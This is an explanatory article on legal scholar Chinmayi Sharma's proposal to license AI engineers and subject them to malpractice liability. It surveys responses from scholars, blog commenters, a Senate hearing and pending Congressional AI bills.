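# Responses to Chinmayi Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

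## What did Sharma propose, and who has responded?

Chinmayi Sharma, an associate professor at Fordham Law School in New York, proposes that the United States license AI engineers, the people who build commercial AI products for the public. Engineers who build these products badly would be disciplined, and people injured by the products could sue them for malpractice. Such a change is called professionalization, which means turning an occupation into a profession with required training, licences, binding standards and discipline by peers. Doctors, lawyers and public accountants in the United States already need a licence, which the body that grants it can take away, but most people who write software don't. Engineers and lawyers have argued for decades over whether they should, and the debate has included AI since late 2023.

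Sharma (2023) sketched the proposal in *Setting a Higher Bar*, written for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The full version, *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, appeared in the *Washington University Law Review* in March 2025. It opens with the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools within months to diagnose patients and predict the spread of the virus. Some went from first design to use in four weeks. One review that Sharma cites examined 62 models for reading chest scans and found none fit for clinical use, although hospitals were already using tools of this kind. Sharma blames basic engineering errors and the decision to sell half-finished products to desperate buyers.

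### The proposal, step by step

Sharma's proposal starts with education. Many leading universities already offer AI degrees with similar courses, but very few require anything on safety, security or ethics. Sharma wants accredited programmes that require these subjects and include some teaching from outside computer science.

A graduate would then need a licence before building AI for sale. A licensing board, created by statute to decide who may practise, would set the conditions. These could include a degree, an examination, some years of work and continuing training, but the Lawfare essay leaves most of them open. It also leaves open whether Congress or the states should act, and it describes a board made up of AI engineers. By 2025 Sharma had settled on a federal board, because the technology crosses state lines, and had added members from outside the profession. The board would also define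 AI engineering and could change the definition later, much as nurse practitioners are now licensed to do work once reserved for physicians. Academic research and open-source work would not require a licence.

Licence holders would have to follow both technical and ethical standards. Technical standards guard against inaccuracy, such as when a model trained on Seattle house prices is used to value homes in Oaxaca. Ethical standards concern whether a system is legitimate, which can be hard to judge even when the system is accurate. Sharma's best example is COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts have used in setting bail and sentences. A high score meant a high chance of reoffending, whatever the defendant's race. Yet among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher score. Researchers showed that no design could make both the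 predictions and the errors even across races, so an engineer who may have no training for it currently has to choose between them.

Sharma models the form of the standards on psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts developed over six years through literature review, field tests and public comment. She finds both the existing AI guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics very thin by comparison.

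A disciplinary tribunal would enforce all this. A colleague or a member of the public could report an engineer who, for example, never audited the training data for privacy violations or bias. The board would investigate, hold a hearing if the complaint was serious, and allow appeals. Its penalties would range from censure, fines and compulsory retraining to loss of the licence.

### Malpractice and the standard of care

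People harmed by an AI product could also sue for malpractice, which a professional commits by falling below the profession's standard of care and causing harm. The outcome would depend on which standard the court applied.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Its engineer tested the tool on records from one city hospital. At a rural hospital, it gives a stroke patient low priority, and the patient waits four hours and suffers lasting brain damage. Testing the tool on a second hospital's records would have taken three weeks and exposed the fault, but hardly any engineers in the field run such a test.

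- **Reasonable care** is the ordinary negligence standard. A jury decides what a prudent person would have done. It may hear about the habits of the trade and still find them careless, and with three weeks' work on one side and a stroke on the other, the engineer probably loses.
- **Customary care** is the standard for doctors and lawyers, and it judges conduct by accepted practice in the profession. Expert witnesses would testify that testing at one hospital was normal, and the engineer probably wins. Had the profession's standards demanded a second hospital, the engineer would probably lose.
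- **Strict liability** is liability for harm without proof of fault. The patient would have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The engineer's diligence would not matter, and the defendant would ordinarily be the company that sold the tool.

Sharma chooses customary care, and presents it as protecting engineers as much as it threatens them. In the essay's medical example, a jury may not assume that a surgeon was negligent just because a patient's broken leg healed short. It has to hear from other physicians. An engineer could follow a minority school of thought if responsible authority in the field supported it.

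That protection works against the patient in the triage case. Where accepted practice is lax, a customary care standard excuses work that a jury might have condemned, so it is very important that the profession write demanding standards before lawsuits arrive. Bryan Choi, a law professor who had written about malpractice for software developers before Sharma's proposal, doubts that AI engineering is ready for a professional standard. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is the reason to professionalize it.

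Licensing and malpractice suits also depend on each other. Sharma argues that courts will refuse to apply customary care to an occupation that has no licensing regime with mandatory standards. With such a regime, third parties as well as customers could sue, and engineers could not avoid liability by putting a disclaimer in a contract. Sharma expects employers to buy the malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, so successful plaintiffs could collect damages.

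### Why regulate the engineer?

Much of Sharma's case for regulating engineers is an argument against relying on anyone else. She argues that government agencies cannot match salaries in the high six figures and that they write rules more slowly than the field changes. For example, some American and European rules apply only to models above a certain amount of computing power. When governments adopted those thresholds, she writes, no widely available model met them, though many were already doing harm. Industry lobbying makes these problems worse. Sharma wants legislators to defer to AI engineers as they defer to cardiologists on the choice between a stent and bypass surgery.

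Lawsuits face different obstacles. Victims may never learn that an AI system harmed them. Those who do must show a concrete and particular injury before a federal court will hear their case, and a biased decision or a loss of privacy may not qualify. They must then prove that the system caused the injury, even though nobody can fully explain how it works. Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what others post, may block some of the remaining suits.

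Sharma argues that malpractice law would avoid many of these barriers, but she supports this claim less well than the rest of her argument. A new ground for suing engineers would not by itself relax the constitutional test for injury or narrow Section 230. Required records of design decisions would help plaintiffs trace faults. But for complaints that a court would dismiss, Sharma relies on the disciplinary tribunal, and the penalties she lists for tribunals punish the engineer without compensating the victim.

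Sharma's most distinctive reason is that licensing would help engineers refuse their employers' demands. A hospital cannot order a physician to see twice as many patients if that would mean negligent treatment, because the physician can cite the profession's standards and refuse. AI engineers could do the same when a manager wants to skip a safety check. If the profession decided that releasing highly capable models as open source was against the public interest, Sharma writes, Meta could not make its engineers do it. A company that paid for malpractice insurance would also have its own reason not to pressure them. All of this requires standards specific enough to cite, and an engineer who objected to something they didn't cover would have about as little protection as today.

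None of this replaces regulation or ordinary lawsuits in Sharma's scheme. She calls both necessary, and insufficient on their own.

### The reception, from 2023 to 2025

The essay appeared on 12 December 2023. A day later, Sharma was the guest on *Could Engineer Licensing Make AI Safer?*, a podcast episode from Techdirt, Mike Masnick's technology-policy blog.

An early written response was Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), a post of 25 March in which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reprinted part of a draft's abstract and added that he saw the appeal but doubted the feasibility. Forty-three comments followed, many about closed shops and how anyone would enforce such a rule. The reprinted abstract also shows how the proposal changed. The essay had proposed licences "to build AI", which the draft limited to commercial products. The published abstract adds ethical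 standards to the draft's technical ones, along with a claim that a profession could turn an individual engineer's wish to do good into a shared culture of responsibility.

On 11 May 2024, the news site Tech Policy Press released a podcast conversation with Sharma, *A Hippocratic Oath for AI?* (Hendrix, 2024). The idea of licensing AI engineers came up in the US Senate four months later, on 17 September, when a Judiciary subcommittee heard four witnesses who had worked in or overseen AI companies. One was David Evan Harris, who had spent five years working on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records the exchange.

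The hearing dealt mainly with a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would require companies engaged in high-risk AI development to have licences. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses, "What good is licensing going to do?" Harris compared it to the licensing of lawyers and doctors, who can no longer practise if they violate their profession's code. Kennedy asked what such a code should contain and whether the government would need a new agency to enforce it. Harris said that there were several interesting proposals, and mentioned that Sharma had been writing about "creating a malpractice regime for engineers who develop AI". Kennedy said he had been about to turn to liability, and asked why existing tort and contract law was inadequate. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, replied that nobody knew how to divide responsibility among the companies that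 build and use a system.

Harris mentioned Sharma's work as one alternative to a new enforcement agency, but hardly endorsed it. He described its malpractice component but left out the licences for engineers. His own recommendations that day were licensing and registration for AI systems and the companies that make them, liability for those companies, and technical markers to identify AI-generated content.

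Sharma described the response so far in an interview with Jim McDermott, published on 4 November 2024 in Sapientia, a publication of Fordham's Center on Religion and Culture. "Some people love the paper, some people hate it," she said. "My goal was provocation." She said her critics made three main points: AI is too young a field to have standard practices, licensing would chill innovation, and licensing boards tend to suppress competition. She disputed the first and granted that the third was a valid concern, which she said the board's design should address.

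Sharma considers innovation closer to discovery than to commercialization. She therefore argues that a rule that left research free but kept some products off the market would do little damage to innovation. This will satisfy people who worry about harm to science, but not those who worry about the supply of products, since Sharma says she would accept fewer of them.

She had also often heard that a libertarian industry would never agree to licensing. She answered that doctors did not want it either, and lobbied against it until patients began suing them in large numbers, when they started lobbying for it. She expected AI to follow the same course after enough harm, and thought political gridlock made strong legislation unlikely in the meantime.

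In February 2025 Sharma appeared on *What Can AI Engineers Learn From Medical Professionals?*, an episode of the podcast Engineering Matters. The other guests were Peter Bannister, who runs a medical-device consultancy, and the pharmacologist David Colquhoun. The final version of Sharma's article followed in March. Later that year Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, made a similar appeal in *Time*, though not in response to Sharma, titled *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025). Suskind traces the idea to a son's white coat ceremony, where new medical students recite an oath.

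Much of this attention came from people close to the work. In her article, Sharma thanks Choi for comments on early drafts, and Schneier, Masnick and Harris for insight into AI and the proposal. The interview came from her own university. The acknowledgements date from 2025, so they don't show whether Schneier, for example, advised her before or after he posted. Schneier and Choi both doubt the proposal despite their connection to her, but such connections make the podcasts and mentions weak evidence that the idea had spread far on its own.

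### What Congress has done

Congress has since moved towards regulating models and the companies that make them. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which bases duties such as independent audits and incident reports on the developer's size. Its co-sponsor Scott Franklin said it focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

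In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on advanced AI as of December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act includes a licensing regime, but it applies to models, which would need approval before release. Hashim and colleagues do not describe any measure that would license individual engineers.

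Sharma had argued specifically against this kind of licensing. She wrote that if the licence belongs to a company or a model, talent gathers around the large firms that can obtain one, whereas an engineer with a personal licence can leave and start a competitor. She may still influence the law through the American Law Institute, a private body whose statements of legal principle judges often consult. Her Georgetown Law faculty profile, *Chinmayi Sharma*, lists her as an adviser to the institute's project on civil liability for AI. But she argues that judges will not give AI engineers a professional standard of care until a legislature makes them a licensed profession.

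## Is AI engineering ready to become a profession?

One of the most common objections to Sharma's proposal is that it comes too early. Critics say that AI engineers don't yet agree on how to do their work well, and that the work changes too fast for anyone to write binding standards for it. Bruce Schneier may have had this in mind when he wrote, in his March 2024 post on Schneier on Security, that the idea "never seemed feasible" and might not be feasible now. He didn't explain why, but some of his readers offered reasons.

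Petri Aukia commented that licensing works once a field moves slowly and its members agree on best practice. Aukia thought many branches of software may have reached that point, but that in a faster field, licensing would end up teaching and testing skills the industry no longer used. A commenter called "cybershow" was more worried about ethics, arguing that doctors and lawyers inherit a much older moral tradition, while software engineering is about 50 years old, and that with AI "we have not even formulated the right questions". These blog comments offer no evidence, but Sharma wants both technical and ethical standards, so she needs to answer both objections.

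### Choi's test for a profession

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, made a much fuller argument about readiness. He did not discuss Sharma's licensing proposal. He asked whether courts should judge AI developers by customary care, which measures professionals against accepted practice in their field. In his theory, courts should do so when three conditions hold:

1. Practitioners have to rely on judgment because the science of the field is uncertain.
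2. Because of that uncertainty, even competent work sometimes causes serious harm.
3. Society needs the service anyway.

Choi sees disagreement among engineers as a reason to prefer the professional standard, customary care, though critics treat it as a reason to wait. Doctors lose patients and lawyers lose cases even when they do everything right, and jurors who see the bad result may blame the practitioner. If this happened often enough, the public might lose faith in a service it needs. Customary care prevents this by making jurors defer to the profession. Choi sees less need for deference where practitioners agree on the right method, because a jury can then apply ordinary reasonable care.

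Choi finds AI a closer case than ordinary software. Programmers write software line by line, and a fault can be anywhere, so testing some inputs reveals little about the others. An AI developer chooses a type of network and some settings, assembles data, and lets an algorithm find the pattern. No theory predicts which settings will work best, so developers work largely by trial and error. In practice, though, they choose from a short list of options. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit, has 30 built-in activation functions, which determine when an artificial neuron fires, and 21 loss functions, which score the model's mistakes. Developers can also hold back some of the data and measure how often the model gives the right answer on it. He therefore thinks that experts could eventually agree on standards for much of this work.

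Choi's account applies better to a system that reads X-rays than to one that generates text. The X-rays held back for testing come with correct answers, but there is often nothing to check a chatbot's reply to a new question against. Choi acknowledges that generated outputs are much harder to test. Because products that generate text, images and code have become so important, agreement is probably further off than his article suggests.

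Choi has little doubt that AI causes harm. A model only approximates the world, so even competent developers will release models that fail. The world may change after training, or a hospital with few resources may adopt a system trained on data from a rich one. An accurate model can also do harm. For example, a credit score may correctly predict who will repay a loan and still reinforce existing inequality.

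Social need was the condition that AI did not clearly meet. People who cannot get a doctor or a lawyer suffer acute hardship, whereas many AI products only improved existing services. When AI did attract public attention, communities often responded with bans. Choi also questioned whether society should let an occupation govern itself when many of its leaders thought self-governance could not work.

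Choi compares AI to early aviation. In 1938, the American Law Institute classed flying as ultrahazardous. Aircraft were hard to control, a crash did serious damage, and flying was not yet "either a common or an essential means of transportation". Manufacturers and operators therefore paid for crashes even when no one had been careless. Choi recommends the same strict liability for AI in the near term. Once AI is part of ordinary life, he would have courts apply a standard of customary care where experts still disagree and reasonable care where they agree.

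### Is AI essential now?

Choi writes in a footnote that malpractice law becomes the best fit when a dangerous activity is "common or essential", and elsewhere that the question will return when AI is an ordinary fixture of everyday society. AI is certainly common by December 2026, so on that reading it is time to revisit the question. But Choi also asks whether AI services are vital or "merely profitable", which is a harder test to pass. A hospital that had reorganized its emergency department around an AI triage tool might struggle without it, while most people could manage without an image generator. Some AI products are probably vital and others are not, which makes it difficult to treat everyone who builds AI as a member of one profession.

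Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell in September 2024, agreed with him about strict liability in the near term but found his treatment of social need "slightly perfunctory". She asked when a service becomes "essential", and whether courts had to choose one standard for all AI work. Even doctors answer to the ordinary standard for some of their acts. She also warned that, because judges choose the standard of care, a court that gave AI developers a professional standard too early might set a precedent that later courts would find hard to undo.

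Later that month, Choi (2024) himself took a more favourable view of customary care in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, an essay for Lawfare. He argued that fault should be the starting point for AI liability and that customary care was "arguably" a better fit than reasonable care, because practices were changing quickly and no single idea of reasonable conduct would suit so many companies and uses. Aukia had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rapid change.

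Choi also gave a reason to doubt strict liability. It works well when developers know how to prevent harm cheaply, because it makes them do so, but otherwise it only penalizes them. He still thought it was the right choice for people who believe AI isn't ready for public release. The essay doesn't discuss social need, the condition that had troubled him most, so it is unclear how he would now deal with it.

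### Who benefits from customary care?

Crootof's review shows how a customary care standard could fail to protect the public in a young field. In March 2023, OpenAI published an account of the harms it expected from its technology and its attempts to reduce them. If someone who suffered one of those harms sued, a jury applying reasonable care could find that OpenAI had done too little, or that it should not have released ChatGPT so widely. Under customary care, OpenAI could reply that it had done far more than most similar companies. Crootof thinks this defence would be credible because the industry had no settled norms for responsible release. The public would then bear the harm.

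Sharma also sees the customary care rule as protection for engineers who follow the best available science. She expects juries to turn against the industry once public enthusiasm for AI fades. Before courts adopted customary care for doctors, she writes, juries were prone to ignore even unanimous expert testimony.

That is a good reason to protect careful engineers, but a lax custom would protect careless ones too. Sharma cites a study of medical malpractice claims which found that the system usually separated valid claims from frivolous ones, but that its mistakes mostly favoured the doctor, which should reassure engineers more than patients. Sharma's best answer to Crootof is that her licensing board would write binding standards, so companies could not simply point to one another's habits, but this works only if a board could write good standards now.

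### Could a board write the standards?

In 2023 Sharma argued that AI engineering already has some of the shared knowledge and practices a profession needs. Developers need to know enough statistics to fit a model to its intended use, though some don't. Researchers can check datasets for bias and test systems for discriminatory behaviour. Developers also use red-teaming, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity in which testers try to make a system malfunction.

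These are real techniques, but a board would also need to know how well they work. In her later article, Sharma quotes two researchers who call red-teaming "largely untested". Choi's Lawfare essay raises a similar problem with NIST's AI risk framework, in which the agency acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".

Sharma also replies that medicine has clear rules even though it is partly an art. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and surgeons may find something mid-operation that upsets the plan. She argues that professions start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them over time. This is her most persuasive reply, because a board could prohibit plainly bad work long before it could define the best work. Choi similarly calls for a list of the worst AI development practices in his Lawfare essay. That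 list could already include selling a triage tool after testing it at only one hospital.

Sharma would handle disagreements among engineers through the customary care standard, which allows for minority schools of thought, such as the view that generative AI should only quote identifiable sources. The board would not have to choose between competing views too soon. But where researchers have properly tested few methods, a court may find it hard to tell a minority school from bad practice.

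The pace of change is more of a problem for Sharma. She observes that engineers once considered cleaning training data the gold standard for dealing with bias, and that it is no longer enough. She uses this example to show that regulators are too slow, but a licensing board would have to keep up too. The psychiatric manual she offers as a model took six years to produce. If a board had taken as long and finished in March 2025, when her article appeared, it would have started more than three years before ChatGPT's release. A board could issue shorter rules and revise them often, but it would lose much of the thoroughness she admires in the manual.

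### Can a profession make its field mature?

Sharma answers Choi by name, arguing that the field's immaturity is a reason to professionalize it. She says engineers already have expertise and good intentions, and a profession would use both to force the field to mature.

This only partly answers Choi. In his theory, disagreement over method is a reason to apply a professional standard. His main reservation was that society did not yet depend on AI, which a licensing board would not change. But Sharma can cite Choi against the narrower objection that a profession needs established customs first. In earlier work on software, which she quotes, he wanted courts to treat developers as professionals to give them a "prospective incentive" to develop basic customs.

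The reply assumes what critics like Aukia dispute. A profession could help a great deal if engineers know how to build safer systems and their employers won't let them, but a board cannot create that knowledge if nobody has it. Sharma's history of medicine includes both situations. Licences and longer courses helped to drive out untrained doctors, but medical schools could teach bacteriology only after scientists had begun to work it out. Both probably apply to AI too. The Covid-19 tools in her opening example failed through basic errors that competent engineers knew how to avoid, and licensing might have prevented some of those errors. It would do much less to help engineers predict how a general-purpose model will handle a request that nobody foresaw.

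Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether licensing has to come first. Sharma thinks courts will insist on it, and cites a 1992 federal case from New Jersey, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital*, in which the court linked malpractice to the trust that professional standards and state licensing create. Choi considers licensing neither necessary nor sufficient. He points out that courts first gave doctors this standard when medicine had little prestige and its education and ethics were still unsettled. The early history favours Choi, but an engineer sued today would have to address the cases Sharma cites.

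### The attempt to license software engineers

The United States has already tried to license people who write software. Hadley reviewed the attempt in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022), published the year before Sharma made her proposal. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed such licences as "premature" and thought them unlikely to make software better or more reliable. In 2013, the national council that sets engineering examinations introduced one for software engineers. The examination ended in April 2019, after 81 people had taken it over five sittings.

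Hadley concludes that licences for AI developers do not look promising. The numbers do show that few software engineers will seek a licence they can work without. But most engineers did not need one, because Texas allowed broad exemptions, enforcement was limited, and other states showed little interest. Sharma would make the licence compulsory for commercial work, so the Texas experience is weak evidence of how that would turn out. It is stronger evidence that legislators and engineers would press for exemptions.

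This history is also a problem for people who advise waiting. Software engineering did not become a licensed profession in the more than 20 years between the first Texas licences and the end of the examination. If the ACM was right that 1998 was too early, time alone did not make the field ready.

### What medicine has that AI lacks

Even if AI engineers agreed on technique, the ethical half of the objection would remain. Four years before Sharma, Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI development with medicine in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, but did so to question the ethical principles being published for AI. At least 84 initiatives had published such principles, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that they would not work as well in AI, which lacked the shared aims, long professional history, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and strong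 legal and professional accountability that made principles effective in medicine.

The lack of shared aims may be the hardest to fix. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well. But an AI developer works for a company that may sell a system to an insurer or a court, and the person the system assesses may want something quite different from all of them. The company and its employees owe their main duties to shareholders. Developers may also never learn how their decisions affected people far away, and Mittelstadt cites evidence that professionals are more likely to behave unethically when they are distant from potential victims.

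Accountancy offers Sharma a better comparison because companies pay accountants, but investors rely on their work. In the Fordham interview, she said that Enron's accountants should have had to care about the public as well as Enron. A profession can therefore owe duties to people other than its clients. But Sharma also notes that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, enforces accounting standards, so the comparison supports outside regulation at least as much as self-government.

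Legal accountability has changed the most among the things Mittelstadt found missing. AI had no unified regulatory framework in 2019. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, which sets duties according to a system's risk, although Choi noted in 2024 that private standards bodies had yet to write the detailed obligations. NIST has published its voluntary framework, and Congress is considering bills on advanced models. These measures mostly concern systems and the companies behind them, and do not give individual developers a shared aim or a licence they could lose.

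Mittelstadt did not oppose licensing, and is quoted by Hadley as calling it "a regulatory oddity" to license people who provide public services but not those who build systems to replace them. Mittelstadt suggested focusing on developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for police. A narrower licence like this would be easier to introduce early, because engineers would have fewer practices to agree on.

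### Would engineers ever accept it?

Even if the field were ready, engineers with libertarian leanings might refuse licensing. Sharma grants that the industry's culture won't change quickly, but she expects engineers to follow standards they helped write more willingly than rules made by officials. She relies mostly on her comparison with doctors, who came to accept licensing after a wave of lawsuits.

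In Sharma's account, patients in nineteenth-century America had reason to sue their doctors, because surgeons reused dropped instruments without sterilizing them again and perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. Competent doctors came to see licensing as a way to prove their competence and shut out incompetent ones.

The comparison with medicine depends on who gets sued. Patients sued their doctors, but people harmed by AI are more likely to sue a company, and Sharma herself argues that such suits rarely succeed. Engineers therefore feel little of the pressure that changed doctors' minds. Malpractice suits might create that pressure, but on her account they would have to wait for licensing, which engineers oppose. Companies could come under pressure sooner. If courts adopted the strict liability that Choi recommended in *AI Malpractice*, companies would have to pay for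 harm however careful their engineers had been. They might then lobby for licensing, hoping that courts would apply a customary care standard instead.

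## Who would need a licence, and could one engineer answer for an AI system?

A licensing law would have to define who counts as an AI engineer, and Sharma leaves that to the licensing board. She is sure that training a model counts as AI engineering and thinks that configuring one probably does. She asks, without answering, whether compiling the training data or testing the model should count too. The board could also create tiers of licence, or let unlicensed people do some of the work.

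Whether the board's definition includes data work matters a great deal, because many of the mistakes Sharma wants to prevent happen when people choose and clean data. Choi points out that companies might hire independent contractors to compile and clean large datasets, then disclaim responsibility for their work. If the definition left out data work, companies would have a second reason to outsource it.

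Readers of Schneier on Security worried about who the definition would cover. One, using the name "tim", wrote, "Define 'engineer'." Another, "cybershow", a signal-processing engineer, asked whether a motor-control filter would count as AI because its statistical model was slightly more elaborate than usual, and whether a colleague who solved the same problem with ordinary step-by-step code could work without a licence.

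The filter might well count as AI under Sharma's description. She calls AI a field that develops computer systems to make intelligent decisions, and she includes even simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and can be done in any spreadsheet. A board could exclude the filter, but it would need a test based on something other than technique. Another commenter, Sasha, suggested looking at what the system could do to people, so that software that controls a car should get proper engineering, while software that draws pictures probably doesn't need it.

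### Research and the Covid-19 tools

Sharma herself distinguishes the practice of AI engineering from the science of it. Licences have traditionally covered people who offer the public an expert service or product. A physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine, and she argues that people who develop models in research labs or scattered open-source communities aren't practising AI engineering either. The 2023 essay has no such exemption, so its rule could have covered a doctoral student's model.

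The exemption fits awkwardly with the Covid-19 tools that open the article. There is strong evidence that those tools were bad. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) found 62 chest-scan models unfit for clinical use. Those models had already passed two rounds of screening, which cut the number of studies from 2,212 to 415 and then to 62.

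The other review that Sharma cites, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* by Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), is broader. By the final update, it covered 731 models or tests of models. Of the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how patients would fare, the reviewers rated 545 at high risk of bias, most often because the samples were too small or the evaluation was poor. They also identified five that performed adequately in sound studies, which Sharma records in a footnote. The same footnote overcounts by calling all 731 "AI systems", since the total includes simple scoring rules and repeated tests of existing models.

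Research teams built many of these tools. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), many teams unwittingly used chest scans of children as their examples of patients without Covid, so their models learned to recognize children. Other models picked up on the fonts in certain hospitals' scan labels. Some hospitals used such tools anyway, and private developers marketed a few. It was hard to find out which tools hospitals were using, because they sometimes said a tool was only for research, and some had signed nondisclosure agreements with the sellers. Sharma cites one paper whose authors reported that their system was screening 1,300 patients a day in sixteen hospitals.

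Suppose a university team publishes one of these models free of charge and a hospital uses it on patients. If practising AI engineering means selling a product, the team needs no licence, and perhaps nobody else involved does either. If it means building something for use on the public, somebody should have had one. The comparison with medicine supports the second reading, because a physician who gives a patient an experimental treatment is practising medicine. Sharma's wording supports both readings, since she refers to "commercial AI products" in her abstract but to systems for "public consumption" in the passage on research. A board would have to choose the second reading to cover the cases in her introduction, and then decide whether the researcher or someone at the hospital needed the licence. It would also have to stop hospitals from avoiding the rule by describing ordinary use as research.

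### Models that anyone can download

Open-source models raise a similar problem. Suppose volunteers release a model, and a company adapts it and sells it to employers for screening job applicants. The volunteers would be exempt, but the company's engineer would probably need a licence, because Sharma expects both the people who build AI and the people who customize it to have the necessary skills. Covering people who customize AI would be a real gain. Sharma cites the facial recognition company Clearview AI, whose founder, she writes, had no real AI engineering talent and worked from open-source code and research papers.

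But the company's engineer would be vouching for a model that strangers had trained. Sharma says that users further down the line may be unable to see or undo the original engineers' decisions. The volunteers would also be hard to sue, and Choi notes that a developer has a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable when someone else has retrained the model and it behaves quite differently. The engineer who answers for the product could therefore be the person who knows least about how it was made. To address this, a board might forbid licence holders to build on models without proper training records. Open-source groups that wanted companies to use their models would then have a reason to keep such records.

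The exemption is also in some tension with Sharma's suggestion that the profession might forbid the open release of highly capable models. Such a ban could still cover engineers at companies like Meta, who would hold licences because they build commercial products, and Sharma thinks Meta's open release was probably a calculated business decision. But Meta's engineers would then commit misconduct by publishing a model that an unlicensed collective could lawfully publish. If the danger comes from what the model can do, it shouldn't matter who publishes it. Sharma allows that research and open-source work may need another kind of regulation, and this problem surely requires it.

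A Schneier on Security commenter called "Passerby" thought licensing was hopeless, because anyone can download a model made anywhere in the world, or build one and share it directly. "Agammamon" added that if AI might cause human extinction, licensing in one country would not help while other countries did not require it. Licensing would indeed do little against criminals or foreign laboratories, but the objection is much weaker for commercial products, which are Sharma's main concern. A company that sells a triage tool to American hospitals has contracts and an address, and the law could require a licensed engineer to approve the tool wherever the underlying model came from.

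### One engineer's seal

An engineer who answered for an AI system would have to answer for many other people's work. Sharma takes her model from construction. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. In her account, the primary civil engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the walkway he wasn't managing, assuming that the engineer in charge of that part would catch any mistake, but nobody did. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his or her own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, finding that the engineer who approves the final design with a seal is legally and ethically responsible for all of it.

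AI products also come from large teams whose members may hardly speak to each other. Sharma suggests that whoever gives final approval should be responsible for everything from the data to the red-teaming, which would keep anyone from shifting the blame to a colleague. Under this proposal, a disciplinary tribunal would punish an engineer who approves a product full of errors.

The commenter Arclight doubted that one engineer could answer for an AI system. A bridge engineer can review the plans and inspect the result, but an AI system's inputs are almost impossible to catalogue and its processes are hard to see into. Clive Robinson, another commenter, added that work on such systems never ends. Unlike a seal on a fixed bridge design, an engineer's seal on an AI product might be out of date after the next update.

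The Covid-19 tools suggest that Arclight was partly right. An engineer who had to sign for one of them could have asked where the comparison scans came from and learned that they showed children. But MIT Technology Review reports that many of the AI researchers lacked the medical knowledge to spot flaws in the data, while many of the medical researchers lacked the mathematical skills to compensate for them. Since few people have both, the signer would have to rely on specialists, and the seal would mean that the right people had checked the system, even if no one engineer understood all of it.

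In the United States, a professional engineer (PE) holds a state licence, may seal designs and answers personally for them. Jacob Brodsky, a PE who commented on Schneier on Security, wrote that engineers already take on liability for the software in safety systems, although most of them cannot evaluate it. They rely instead on technical standards that specify tests and proof of performance. The same approach could work for AI if the tests were good enough, but Sharma concedes that AI regularly performs worse in the real world than diligent testing suggests.

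Brodsky would not sign off on AI for a life-safety system, expected most other professional engineers to refuse too, and saw no point in licensing AI. But such refusals are one of the main things Sharma wants from a licence. Sasha made the same point about engineering in general, saying that an employer cannot compel an engineer to seal a document. If every qualified engineer refused, though, patients would lose the good tools along with the bad. If only most refused, companies would look for those willing to sign, and the public would depend on how strictly the board policed them.

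A commenter called "ImGettingTooOldForThis" expected companies to use the licence against their own staff. Software engineers have no veto over bad designs, and chief security officers can face jail over breaches that their superiors wouldn't let them report. Licensing, the commenter wrote, would similarly "[o]ffload the risk & blame onto some poor sap" while executives stayed safe. This is a serious objection to an engineer's seal, because the Hyatt rule makes an engineer answer for the whole project without giving that engineer control of the budget or the deadline.

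Before Sharma published her proposal, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) proposed a version that deals with part of this problem. When NIST asked for advice on its AI risk framework, the society recommended putting a licensed professional engineer or a certified individual in charge of protecting the public, with authority to approve or reject a project's methods. An engineer with that veto would be a much less convenient scapegoat, although the company could still choose whom to appoint.

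### Who would pay?

Choi's Lawfare essay describes two ways the law could treat AI developers who negligently cause harm. He does not discuss Sharma's proposal, but the choice bears directly on it. If developers remain ordinary employees, their employer shares liability for what they do within the scope of their jobs, so it has good reason to buy insurance and defend them in court. If they become professionals, each would probably need individual or group malpractice insurance. No such product existed when he wrote in 2024, and insurers would have to experiment with the price. Choi does not think a licence is essential to treating developers as professionals, though he grants that it would screen out unqualified people.

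Sharma in effect combines the two, since her engineers would be professionals whose employers paid for their insurance. She expects employers to pay because this is normal in other professions and because AI engineers are scarce enough to demand it. A company that carried the insurance would also hesitate before telling its engineers to do something dangerous. In the later article, Sharma compares this to the boards hospitals use to review patients' deaths, partly to reassure themselves that malpractice was not the cause.

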